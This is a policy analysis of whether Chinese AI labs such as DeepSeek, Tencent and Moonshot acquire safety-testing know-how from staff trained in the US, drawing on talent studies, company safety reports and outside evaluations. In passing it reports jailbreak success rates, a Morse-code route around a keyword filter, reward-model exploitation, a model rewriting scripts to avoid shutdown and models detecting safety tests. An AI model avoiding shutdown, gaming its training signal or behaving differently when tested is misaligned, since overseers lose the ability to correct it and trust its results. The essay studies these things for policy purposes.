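The best evidence on DeepSeek's staff comes from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It traced the careers of people credited on the company's first five papers. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4. Both editions give special attention to a "Key Team" of 31 people who worked on every paper.

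| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Some US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 with known affiliations | 10 of 31 |

The 53.5 percent figure leaves out 85 authors whose affiliations are unknown. The share would be 65 percent if all of them had worked only in China, and 41 percent if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent. In the 2025 edition, the ten authors whose profiles listed no affiliation had published an average of about four papers, so they were probably junior people who hadn't had much time to go abroad.

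Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 worked only on labeling data and 17 on business and compliance. Nearly all of the Key Team, by contrast, are researchers or engineers, and only about a third of them have purely Chinese records. Foreign experience therefore seems to be more common among the people who mattered most to the models.

The Key Team figures are hard to reconcile, though. Anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five, so if the team still has 31 members, they should be the same people. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 to 10. Some members may have taken posts abroad, the database may have changed, or the stricter rule for including authors in 2026 may have changed who counts as a member.

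The study presents researchers' return to China as an American failure to keep talent. Most of the 13 people who had spent five or more years in the United States went back, and a longer stay did not make people more likely to remain. But everyone in the sample had helped write a paper for a company in China, so it isn't surprising that most live there. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and found that most had stayed.

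The study is more useful as a record of what DeepSeek's staff could have learned abroad. Of the 49 people with US ties in the 2025 edition, 31 had stayed for one year. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) calls such returns a key mechanism for transferring knowledge. However, the study measured where people had been and how often others cited them, not what they brought back, and it does not cover safety practice.

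### What the records miss

Zegart and Johnston took their data from OpenAlex, a public catalog of research papers that links authors to institutions. Someone who visited Stanford for a semester and published one paper might appear to have spent a year in the United States. The catalog would miss an engineer who tested models at a US lab for three years but published nothing. It also misses internships that led to no paper and anything people learn from friends at other companies.

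Some of the records probably belong to other people with the same names. For example, the study lists Zhenda Xie, who works on the architecture of DeepSeek's models, as having spent eight years at UCLA and Optica, a scientific society for optics. It lists Dejian Yang, one of the main contributors to the R1 reasoning model, at the British arm of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. It also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which would be surprising for a Zhejiang University graduate who founded a hedge fund in 2015 and DeepSeek in 2023.

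Mixing up two people can add a foreign post to a record but can't remove one, so this error makes DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. Long stays in America are especially doubtful, because a record that combines several people's careers tends to show more years abroad. But a catalog can also split one person's papers between two profiles, which would hide real foreign experience.

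Researchers who trained in China at an American company's laboratory are a separate case. At least two core contributors to R1, Zhihong Shao and Zhibin Gou, had been interns at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, according to labindex, an online directory of AI labs and their staff. Both earned graduate degrees at Tsinghua University. At DeepSeek they worked on mathematical reasoning, and Gou also helped oversee the final phase of R1's training.

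Zegart and Johnston classified institutions by location, and their list of US institutions does not include Microsoft. Someone whose only contact with an American company was an internship at its Beijing laboratory would therefore count as trained entirely in China. MacroPolo classifies institutions by headquarters, so it would count the same laboratory as American.

The study does include one Microsoft tie. It lists Daya Guo, another core contributor to R1, at Microsoft Research (United Kingdom), which may be a mistake for the laboratory in Beijing. Researchers who never left China may still have learned from an American company. This may matter less for safety, since the known interns later worked on mathematics and there is no sign that they learned in Beijing how to test for dangerous abilities.

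### Universities, hospitals and one frontier lab

The 2025 edition lists all 65 US institutions that DeepSeek authors had ties to, 40 of which are universities or colleges. Many of the others are hospitals, drug companies or organizations with no obvious connection to AI, such as FuelCell Energy and Creative Commons. Some of these are probably further cases of mistaken identity.

Google is the only company on the list that trains frontier models. Counting each author's link to each institution separately, there are 72 ties, of which 47 are to universities and one is to Google. That one tie may not mean that someone brought Google's methods to DeepSeek. OpenAlex listed Google as the author's current affiliation in early 2025, so the person may have moved from DeepSeek to Google, or the record may belong to someone else with the same name.

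The study found at most one person among the 223 people credited on the first five papers who might have carried safety practice from an American frontier lab, and that person may never have worked on safety. Others could have joined since, as the number of authors with US ties has grown by 31. The data also leave out anyone who published nothing at a US lab. But if DeepSeek had recruited several experienced safety testers from OpenAI or Anthropic before 2025, some would probably have appeared in the data, because the long reports on those companies' models credit many of their staff.

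### What DeepSeek has published about safety

DeepSeek's fullest account of its safety work is about R1, a model it released in January 2025. Nature published the peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September, and a safety report accompanies it. The report includes test scores collected in April 2025, so DeepSeek did at least part of the testing after it released the model.

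DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe to train a second model that scores R1's answers for safety, including the reasoning R1 writes before its final answer. It used these scores, along with scores for helpfulness, to train R1 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. It had found that R1 could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring if it was trained on the scores for longer.

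*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a further safeguard in DeepSeek's own chat service. A program compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to the V3 model with instructions to check it against 11 safety standards, and the service can then withdraw the answer. The standards include weapons, self-harm, privacy and compliance with local law. DeepSeek published the full instructions, so other companies can copy them.

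A keyword list like DeepSeek's is easier to evade than a first check like Anthropic's, which reads the model's internal activity. For instance, a request in Morse code would presumably contain none of the keywords.

To test all this, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, and its verdicts matched those of people more than 95 percent of the time in a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are pieces of text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The percentages of unsafe answers were:

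| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the keyword and review system | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With its extra safeguard, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models, mainly because the service refused 87 percent of the requests. The results without the safeguard matter more, because anyone can download R1 and run it that way. DeepSeek described the safety of the model itself as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, but R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. This comparison is a little unfair to R1, since the American models' results include their companies' external safeguards.

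V3 and R1 share a base model, but jailbreaks worked far better on R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also found evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3. To its credit, DeepSeek measured this weakness itself and published the result. It also advised developers who run R1 to add a similar review system.

DeepSeek added six public sets of safety questions, one of them from Anthropic, and a test in 50 languages. The testing is more thorough than the company's reputation might suggest, but it measures what a model will say. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that stronger reasoning could make dangerous plans produced by R1 more workable, but the report includes no test of how much the model could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network.

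The reports on later models concentrate on performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares its model with others on general knowledge, mathematics, coding, web search and tool use. It mentions "human alignment" training, which DeepSeek combined with training in reasoning and agent tasks, but gives few details of the alignment training. The V4 report's table of contents lists separate sections on Chinese writing and office work but has no heading about safety. DeepSeek may have tested these models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. Still, V4 is far more capable than R1, and outsiders have less information for judging its safety.

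### Inability or choice

DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a Chinese lab can approach the frontier without hiring many people from American ones. It doesn't show that foreign experience was useless, because most of the Key Team may have had some. In the 2026 edition, the 80 authors with US ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, although mistaken identities may have inflated that figure. But their ties were overwhelmingly to universities, so DeepSeek's engineers must have learned how to train a frontier model mostly from papers, one another and their own failed experiments.

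DeepSeek's staff may not be able to learn safety testing the way they learned to train models. A team that trains a model badly finds out quickly, because the model gets mathematics problems wrong or writes code that doesn't run, but nothing similar alerts a team to a weak safety test. DeepSeek's success therefore involved a skill that people can learn by trial and error, while the case that researchers carry know-how between labs is strongest for skills that are hard to learn that way.

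The R1 safety report fits this distinction. Refusals are easy to measure. DeepSeek's staff wrote the questions, counted the unsafe answers and found a serious weakness, apparently without anyone who had done the same job at a US lab. They had plenty of written help, including public test questions, and used an American model to grade the answers. This supports the view that refusal training does not depend much on unwritten skill. DeepSeek has published nothing comparable on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, so we cannot tell whether its staff could do that equally well.

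DeepSeek may have left safety results out of the V4 report because it had other priorities, though the omission could also be a sign that it lacked researchers who had brought safety know-how from US labs. The staff who evaluated R1 already had the 1,120 questions and the software, so they could have run the same test on V4 and added a page of results. A lack of skill therefore can't explain the omission. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* contrasts early OpenAI, which it describes as driven by the idea of safe superintelligence, with DeepSeek, which combined ambitions for human-level AI with open-source idealism and national pride. A company with those aims might well put its best people on efficiency and leave safety to whoever runs the chat service.

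DeepSeek also chose to let anyone download its models, which directly makes them less safe. The company reports that its review system cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4 percent, but people who run the model themselves don't have to use that system. DeepSeek's leaders already had these figures, so they didn't need an experienced tester from Anthropic to tell them how dangerous this was.

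The American company xAI shows that access to experienced people is not enough either. It could recruit safety testers from neighboring companies in California without visa or export-control problems, yet it received the same failing grade as DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's index. If DeepSeek's weak safeguards are also mainly a matter of priorities, hiring a researcher with unwritten safety know-how would have changed little unless she had persuaded its leaders to care about what she knew.

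## What organisations led by returnees have done about safety

DeepSeek is only one company, and its weak safeguards could have many causes. If researchers bring safety know-how back to China, companies whose leaders studied or worked in the United States should test their models better than companies whose leaders did neither. Six leading companies are suitable for this comparison: Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

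### Who leads the six companies

Three of the companies have a leader who studied or worked in the United States. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Wu Yonghui, who runs ByteDance's Seed unit, came from Google DeepMind, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, came from OpenAI.

DeepSeek's founder studied at Zhejiang University, and researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Alibaba is harder to classify because it has reportedly hired a researcher from Google DeepMind for its Qwen team, but hiring one researcher doesn't make the team returnee-led.

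What these people could have learned about safety also depends on when they were in America. Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, a few years before US labs began testing models systematically for dangerous abilities, so he can't have learned to do it in Pittsburgh. Wu is a better test case, because Google DeepMind had already published a safety framework when he left for ByteDance in early 2025. But TechNode (2025) described his new job as overseeing infrastructure and algorithm design for large models, which is not safety work.

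### What the companies have published

Until the fall of 2026, Chinese AI companies published very little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released since 2021 by nine companies, including these six. It found safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those results were out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the 857 models were presumably minor versions. Still, with so few results, no company can have had a long record of publishing them.

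SemiAnalysis stopped counting on September 15, and most of the six companies have announced something since. Z.ai decided slightly earlier to release GLM-5.3 in stages, and the newsletter *AI Safety in China* had covered the decision by September 10 (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Z.ai reviewed the model's security before releasing the weights (the files that let anyone run a model). In October ByteDance began hiring for Seed's safety department, and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model.

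Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. Thorbecke reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside group to test its V4 Pro model. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Tencent's card is the most promising evidence that a returnee made a difference. Yao, its chief AI scientist, used to work at OpenAI, which publishes similar cards, and Tencent was ahead of its Chinese rivals. However, anyone can download OpenAI's cards and copy the format, and no public evidence shows that Yao suggested it. The card also wasn't ready on launch day. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on November 4, it promised the card "in the coming days".

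Tencent and Moonshot, which both have US-trained leaders, also each chose to make a model less capable in a dangerous area, despite the disadvantage to themselves. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4 so that the model would be less useful to attackers.

A simpler explanation is that both companies release their models' weights. Once the weights are out, a developer can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Weakening a dangerous ability before release is one of the few protections left, and a team could reach that conclusion without experience at a US lab.

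ByteDance has created two departments with "safety" in their descriptions, which makes its announcements easy to misread. In August, TechNode (2026) reported on a new AI data and safety department under Wang Yinglei, who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department mostly finds, generates, cleans and grades training data. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* describes it as a data organization of about 1,000 people, and counting them as safety staff would make ByteDance look far ahead of its rivals.

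Commitments to future testing don't clearly distinguish the companies either. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries, including Z.ai, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. None of the Chinese signatories had kept its promises by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of domestic commitments in 2025.

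### What outside testers found

Outside tests can show how a company's models behave, beyond what the company chooses to publish, but they cover the six companies unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the best-known safety ranking, graded Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in July. It left out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, the three companies with a leader who returned from the United States.

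The three companies it did grade scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47 out of 4.3. All three failed on risk assessment, the part closest to testing for dangerous abilities, and none had published a safety framework. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. They considered Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to return the institute's survey. All this evidence dates from before June 3, so it doesn't cover the changes in the fall.

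Government testers have examined models from both Z.ai and Moonshot. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had reported no safeguard results of its own.

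Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's safeguards did not prevent Kimi K3 from attempting to develop attacks either. Kimi K3 was also the more dangerous of the two models, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in to a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

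On the one kind of task that both evaluations covered, the company with a US-trained founder did no better than the one that Tsinghua researchers started. CAISI's earlier reports don't help distinguish between the companies, because the safeguards on the Chinese models CAISI tested were consistently weak, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

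Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the closest thing to a common test of several companies. Concordia AI is a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and governance. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance but could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control.

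With guardrails on, DeepSeek's V4 Pro behaved at least as safely as the comparable open-weight models in the test. So DeepSeek, which has few staff from American labs, at least kept up with its Chinese rivals by this measure. V4 Pro did worse than the other models at refusing to persuade people on harmful topics. Determined attackers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points.

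In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. But the model often appeared to recognize this kind of test, and Concordia AI warned readers to interpret the results carefully.

Moonshot's models raise the same problem. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on a measure of whether models notice they are being evaluated, in tests by Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. An experienced tester could help a company judge how far to trust such a model's test results.

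### What six companies can show

The table summarises the public record. "None known" means that no published example has been found, not that the company has done nothing.

| Company | Leaders' US experience | Commitments or frameworks | Safety work reported with latest flagship | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | None known | Kimi K3.1 Pro: reduced cyber abilities; no test results known | UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop cyberattack tasks |
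| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui: Google DeepMind | Safety department announced in October 2026; no framework known | None known | None known |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu: OpenAI | No framework known | Hy4: 81-page system card, less cybersecurity training data | Independent tests in the system card |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | One reported recruit from Google DeepMind | No framework as of June 2026 | New guardrails; stronger version kept closed | Future of Life Institute: D- |
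| Z.ai | Founders came from Tsinghua; no US lab experience known | Signed the Seoul commitments; no framework as of June 2026 | GLM-5.3: security reviews and staged release | Future of Life Institute: D-; CAISI: mixed safeguards on GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek | Founder studied in China; staff mostly trained there | Absent from second round of domestic commitments; no framework as of June 2026 | V4 Pro: commissioned outside assessment | Future of Life Institute: F; Concordia AI: safer than the previous version, but vulnerable to jailbreaks |

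There is no clear difference in safety work between organisations led by returnees and the others. Independent testers have evaluated the latest flagship models from both Tencent and DeepSeek, only one of which is led by a returnee. Z.ai, which had no leader from a US lab, was the first to act on safety in the fall. Seed had no dedicated safety department until October, although a former Google vice president led it.

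Even a perfect match between US-trained leaders and good testing would have been weak evidence. Suppose three of the six companies tested their models well for reasons unrelated to their leaders. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the chance that those three would be exactly the ones with US-trained leaders is 1 in 20. If we would have been just as struck to find that only the other three tested well, the chance of one result or the other is 1 in 10.

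That calculation also treats the companies as independent, which they aren't. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Moonshot, according to Fortune (2026). All six answer to the Chinese government, which has announced plans for an AI law. Its September safety framework added the risk of losing control of a model. If a regulator's warning persuaded all six to do more testing in the same two months, their leaders' careers would explain little of the increase.

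The organisations also differ in size and strategy. Alibaba can keep its strongest model closed because it can earn money from the model in other ways, such as through cloud services. A smaller company that depends on outside developers may feel it has to release its weights. Moonshot is much younger than Tencent, which has had decades to build a security staff.

How dangerous a company's models are may matter more than any of this. DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, so DeepSeek may have felt less need to test it. Z.ai became more cautious with a model that was much better at cyberattacks. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of trials, while GLM-5.2 never did, according to an Anthropic post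 quoted by Willison (2026) in *Simon Willison’s Weblog*. Z.ai wouldn't have needed a recruit from OpenAI to notice this improvement.

### Safety researchers who trained abroad

People who run safety groups in China should be a better source of information about safety know-how than heads of companies, most of whom built their careers on making models more capable. The number of people running such groups has also grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier safety a month and identified 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that the monthly figure had reached 57 by April 2026 and that the groups were concentrated in universities.

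Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked at IBM Research in New York for more than a decade. In 2025 his lab and Concordia AI published a plan for managing frontier risks, along with results from the lab's own tests. He also chairs a national group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognizing one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

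Zhou worked mainly on language technology at IBM and left in 2017, so he can't have brought home a method for testing today's models. But he may have learned a good deal about running a large laboratory and working with foreign colleagues. According to AI Frontiers, the lab's tests build on global best practices, which suggests that its staff also learned from published work.

Yang Yaodong leads an alignment group at Peking University. He earned his doctorate at University College London, where he studied how several AI agents learn together, and taught at King's College London, so his experience abroad is British rather than American. His group has released BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers labeled for safety, and Safe RLHF, a training method that scores helpfulness and harm separately. He could have brought back general skill in training models by reward, which his group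 then applied to safety, but that would not be safety know-how learned abroad.

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Of the three, he has built the organisation whose work is closest to the imaginary engineer's, since it tests Chinese models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. However, his background is in policy, and he wrote Concordia's DeepSeek assessment with four colleagues.

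It is unclear whether any of the three credits time abroad for what it built. As reasons to trust its expertise, Concordia AI cites the monitoring platform it runs for frontier AI risks and its selection for a European Commission workshop on outside evaluators, but it doesn't mention where its staff studied. This omission is unsurprising in a report written to establish the organisation's credentials, so it is only slight evidence that foreign training didn't matter.

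China has also trained safety leaders itself. Zeng Yi, who earned his doctorate at Beijing University of Technology, is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and served on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. A researcher who studied only people like Zhou would credit their success to foreign training and miss that Zeng reached a similar position without it.

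None of these people is known to have tested models for dangerous abilities at a US frontier lab. They may have brought back useful contacts, research skills and an interest in safety. But there is no well-documented example of the main case in question, someone who runs such tests at a US lab and then sets them up at a Chinese one.

### A better test

A better study would follow individual hires rather than classify whole companies by their leaders. It could be done in six steps:

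1. Choose the companies and the models before looking at the results. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count would be a good start, using only their main models, so that dozens of minor versions don't swamp the rest.
2. Find the people who joined from US labs, and record when each one started work. Contributor lists, public profiles and company announcements would identify many of them. The search has to include junior testers, who seldom make the news.
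3. Rate each person's earlier safety work. Someone who ran dangerous-capability tests or built safeguards would get the highest rating, someone who trained models to refuse requests a middle one, and someone who worked only on capabilities the lowest. The raters should not know what happened at the new company.
4. Rate each company's testing before and after the hire. Raters could check whether it tested for dangerous abilities, described its elicitation, finished before launch and changed a release because of the results.
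5. Make the same comparison over the same months at companies that made no such hire.
6. Interview the recruits, their colleagues and people at the comparison companies about what changed and why.

The fifth step is needed because all the companies may be improving at once. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the hiring companies' average ratings before and after the hire, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ those of the other companies. The estimated effect of the hire is (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁). For example, if the hiring companies rise from 2 to 7 points out of 10 while the others rise from 2 to 5, the estimated effect is 2 points, whereas looking only at the hiring companies would give 5.

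This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That could easily be wrong, because a company that has just decided to take safety seriously will both hire a tester and test more. The researchers should check whether the company's testing had started to improve before the tester arrived. They should also look at companies that hired someone from a US lab who had never done safety work. If testing improves just as much after those hires, the testers' safety skills probably don't explain the improvement at the other companies.

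Ratings of published documents can also mislead because a company can learn to write a longer system card without getting better at testing. Open-weight models allow a more direct measure. A skilled outside team could rerun the company's own tests on the same model and see how much higher a score it could get. If the company found that a model completed 2 percent of a set of dangerous tasks and the outsiders got it to complete 20 percent, the company's elicitation was poor. The weights of older models remain available, so the team could test models released before and after the hire.

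Job advertisements would help establish the dates. Epoch AI, a research group, collected more than 1,600 from six Chinese AI companies, five of which are in the table above. If a company advertised for a biosecurity tester before the recruit joined, that would suggest it had already decided to do the work. Tests by CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated institute, would be less useful. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers a program that companies can register for, but the program's published results mostly don't name the companies.

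The interviewers should ask what a recruit could do that her colleagues couldn't, and whether the colleagues could have learned it from a paper. They should not ask for a former employer's confidential information. They should also let people speak anonymously, because some may fear that an innocent account of their work will sound like an admission of wrongdoing.

The results would favor the view that people carry know-how if elicitation improved soon after experienced testers arrived, improved less at other companies, and did not improve after companies hired people who only build models. The evidence would be especially persuasive if the testers' new colleagues could describe a mistake they had kept making until a tester pointed it out.

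People who doubt that recruits bring safety know-how would have the better case if testing improved equally everywhere, or improved before the recruits arrived. Their case would also be stronger if colleagues said that a new regulation, an outside tester or a published paper had changed their methods. If companies with experienced recruits publish more and delay more launches, but are no better at drawing out their models' dangerous abilities, that would suggest the recruits brought expectations about how a lab should behave rather than skill at testing.

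Three qualifying hires would be enough to start. If three of the nine companies hired experienced testers, the chance that those three would show the largest improvements by luck is about 1.2 percent, because there are 84 possible sets of three. But if the study found no effect, three hires would be too few to rule one out, especially if one of the recruits had ended up working on something else.

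## Ways safety practice reaches Chinese labs without anyone changing jobs

Chinese companies began publishing much more about safety within a few months of one another in 2026, which a handful of new recruits can't easily explain. The companies could also have learned from published work, from meetings with foreigners, or by training on American models' answers. They can learn a written method from a paper and pick up some of a skilled tester's judgment by spending time beside her, but a model's answers show them only its outward behavior.

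### Frameworks, tests and software

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is the clearest example of a written method reaching China. It defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. If a model is in the red zone, its development or release should be suspended.

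Much of the Shanghai framework resembles American companies' policies. It has its own versions of capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release, both of which METR lists among the elements those policies share. But it adds its own way of setting thresholds, based on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

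The tests that accompanied Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework drew on American and British work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in identifying frontier risks. For tasks in which models use tools, the lab ran Inspect, free testing software from the British AI safety institute. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the lab's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to American and British practice.

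The lab tested 18 American, Chinese and European models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models copying themselves to other machines. None crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the lab said it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about its own models, so this kind of caution seems to spread well through written documents.

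In version 1.5 of the report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested five of the risks on 13 newer models and expanded the lab's cyberattack test to 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models solved the easy and medium ones quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they seldom recovered from their own errors.

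That ceiling may be a limit of the models, or it may partly reflect how the lab set them up. The lab had good software, a sensible list of risks and plenty of models, but it couldn't determine from these which explanation was right.

A company that wants its own safety framework can adapt a sample that METR (2025) released into the public domain and also provides in Chinese. The sample is written as if by an imaginary AI developer, with placeholders for the company to fill in. Commitments have spread in the same way. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed promises that AI Frontiers describes as closely mirroring the ones companies made in Seoul.

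The method has now reached at least one company that builds frontier models, Z.ai. Three of its employees worked with Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a version for models whose weights anyone can download. It keeps the six stages and the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework's second edition. It also advises developers to test their own model by attacking it as an outsider would, retraining it for harmful tasks or editing its weights, because ordinary questions and answers reveal only a lower bound on the worst it can do.

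A Z.ai engineer can follow that instruction without having met anyone from OpenAI, but she still has to choose the harmful training data, decide how long to train and judge whether a disappointing result means the model is safe. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same phrase, so the written methods in both countries leave roughly the same decision to judgment.

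Somebody also has to read the foreign papers and see their value, a role Cohen and Levinthal give to "gatekeepers." Experience abroad may have helped Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI notice useful methods sooner, even if they brought none home. Publications are therefore a better substitute for the know-how researchers carry between labs than for people with foreign experience.

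### Visits and scientists' dialogues

In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) summarized Politico's original report in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The delegation's discussions in America covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate a slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said American researchers most wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

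The reported information went mostly from Beijing to San Francisco. Maxwell doesn't mention either side demonstrating testing methods, though people may have discussed their work between meetings. Such a demonstration could have mattered a good deal, because Concordia AI tests Chinese models itself. A visitor who learned a better way to draw out a dangerous ability could have used it on DeepSeek's next model without joining DeepSeek.

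Visits can pass on skill, as they did among Collins's laser builders and the Glasgow physicists, but those scientists saw the equipment working and could question the people who had mastered it. A briefing on national approaches to safety does not offer that kind of contact.

Earlier dialogues were also limited by who attended. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, according to DailyAI, citing the Financial Times. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu reportedly did not attend. The professors would still have had to pass anything they learned about testing on to companies.

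More recent meetings have come closer to technical work. Concordia AI and FAR.AI, an American research organization, held a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai in July 2026, and Tse and colleagues credit its participants with useful contributions to their framework. Wagner and Lindblad reported that the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio joined Zhou and others that month at Concordia's safety forum, where they discussed open weights and self-improving AI systems. Discussions like these don't give anyone much practice, though they can improve a document.

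Meetings may do more to change priorities. Chinese scientists took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and in a public statement on AI extinction risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced how this helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, although economic growth still came first. If Chinese companies' testing is weak mainly because of their priorities, as DeepSeek's record suggests, changing those priorities could help more than teaching elicitation.

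### Talks between the two governments

Official talks have passed on even less about safety methods. The first round, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start again (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

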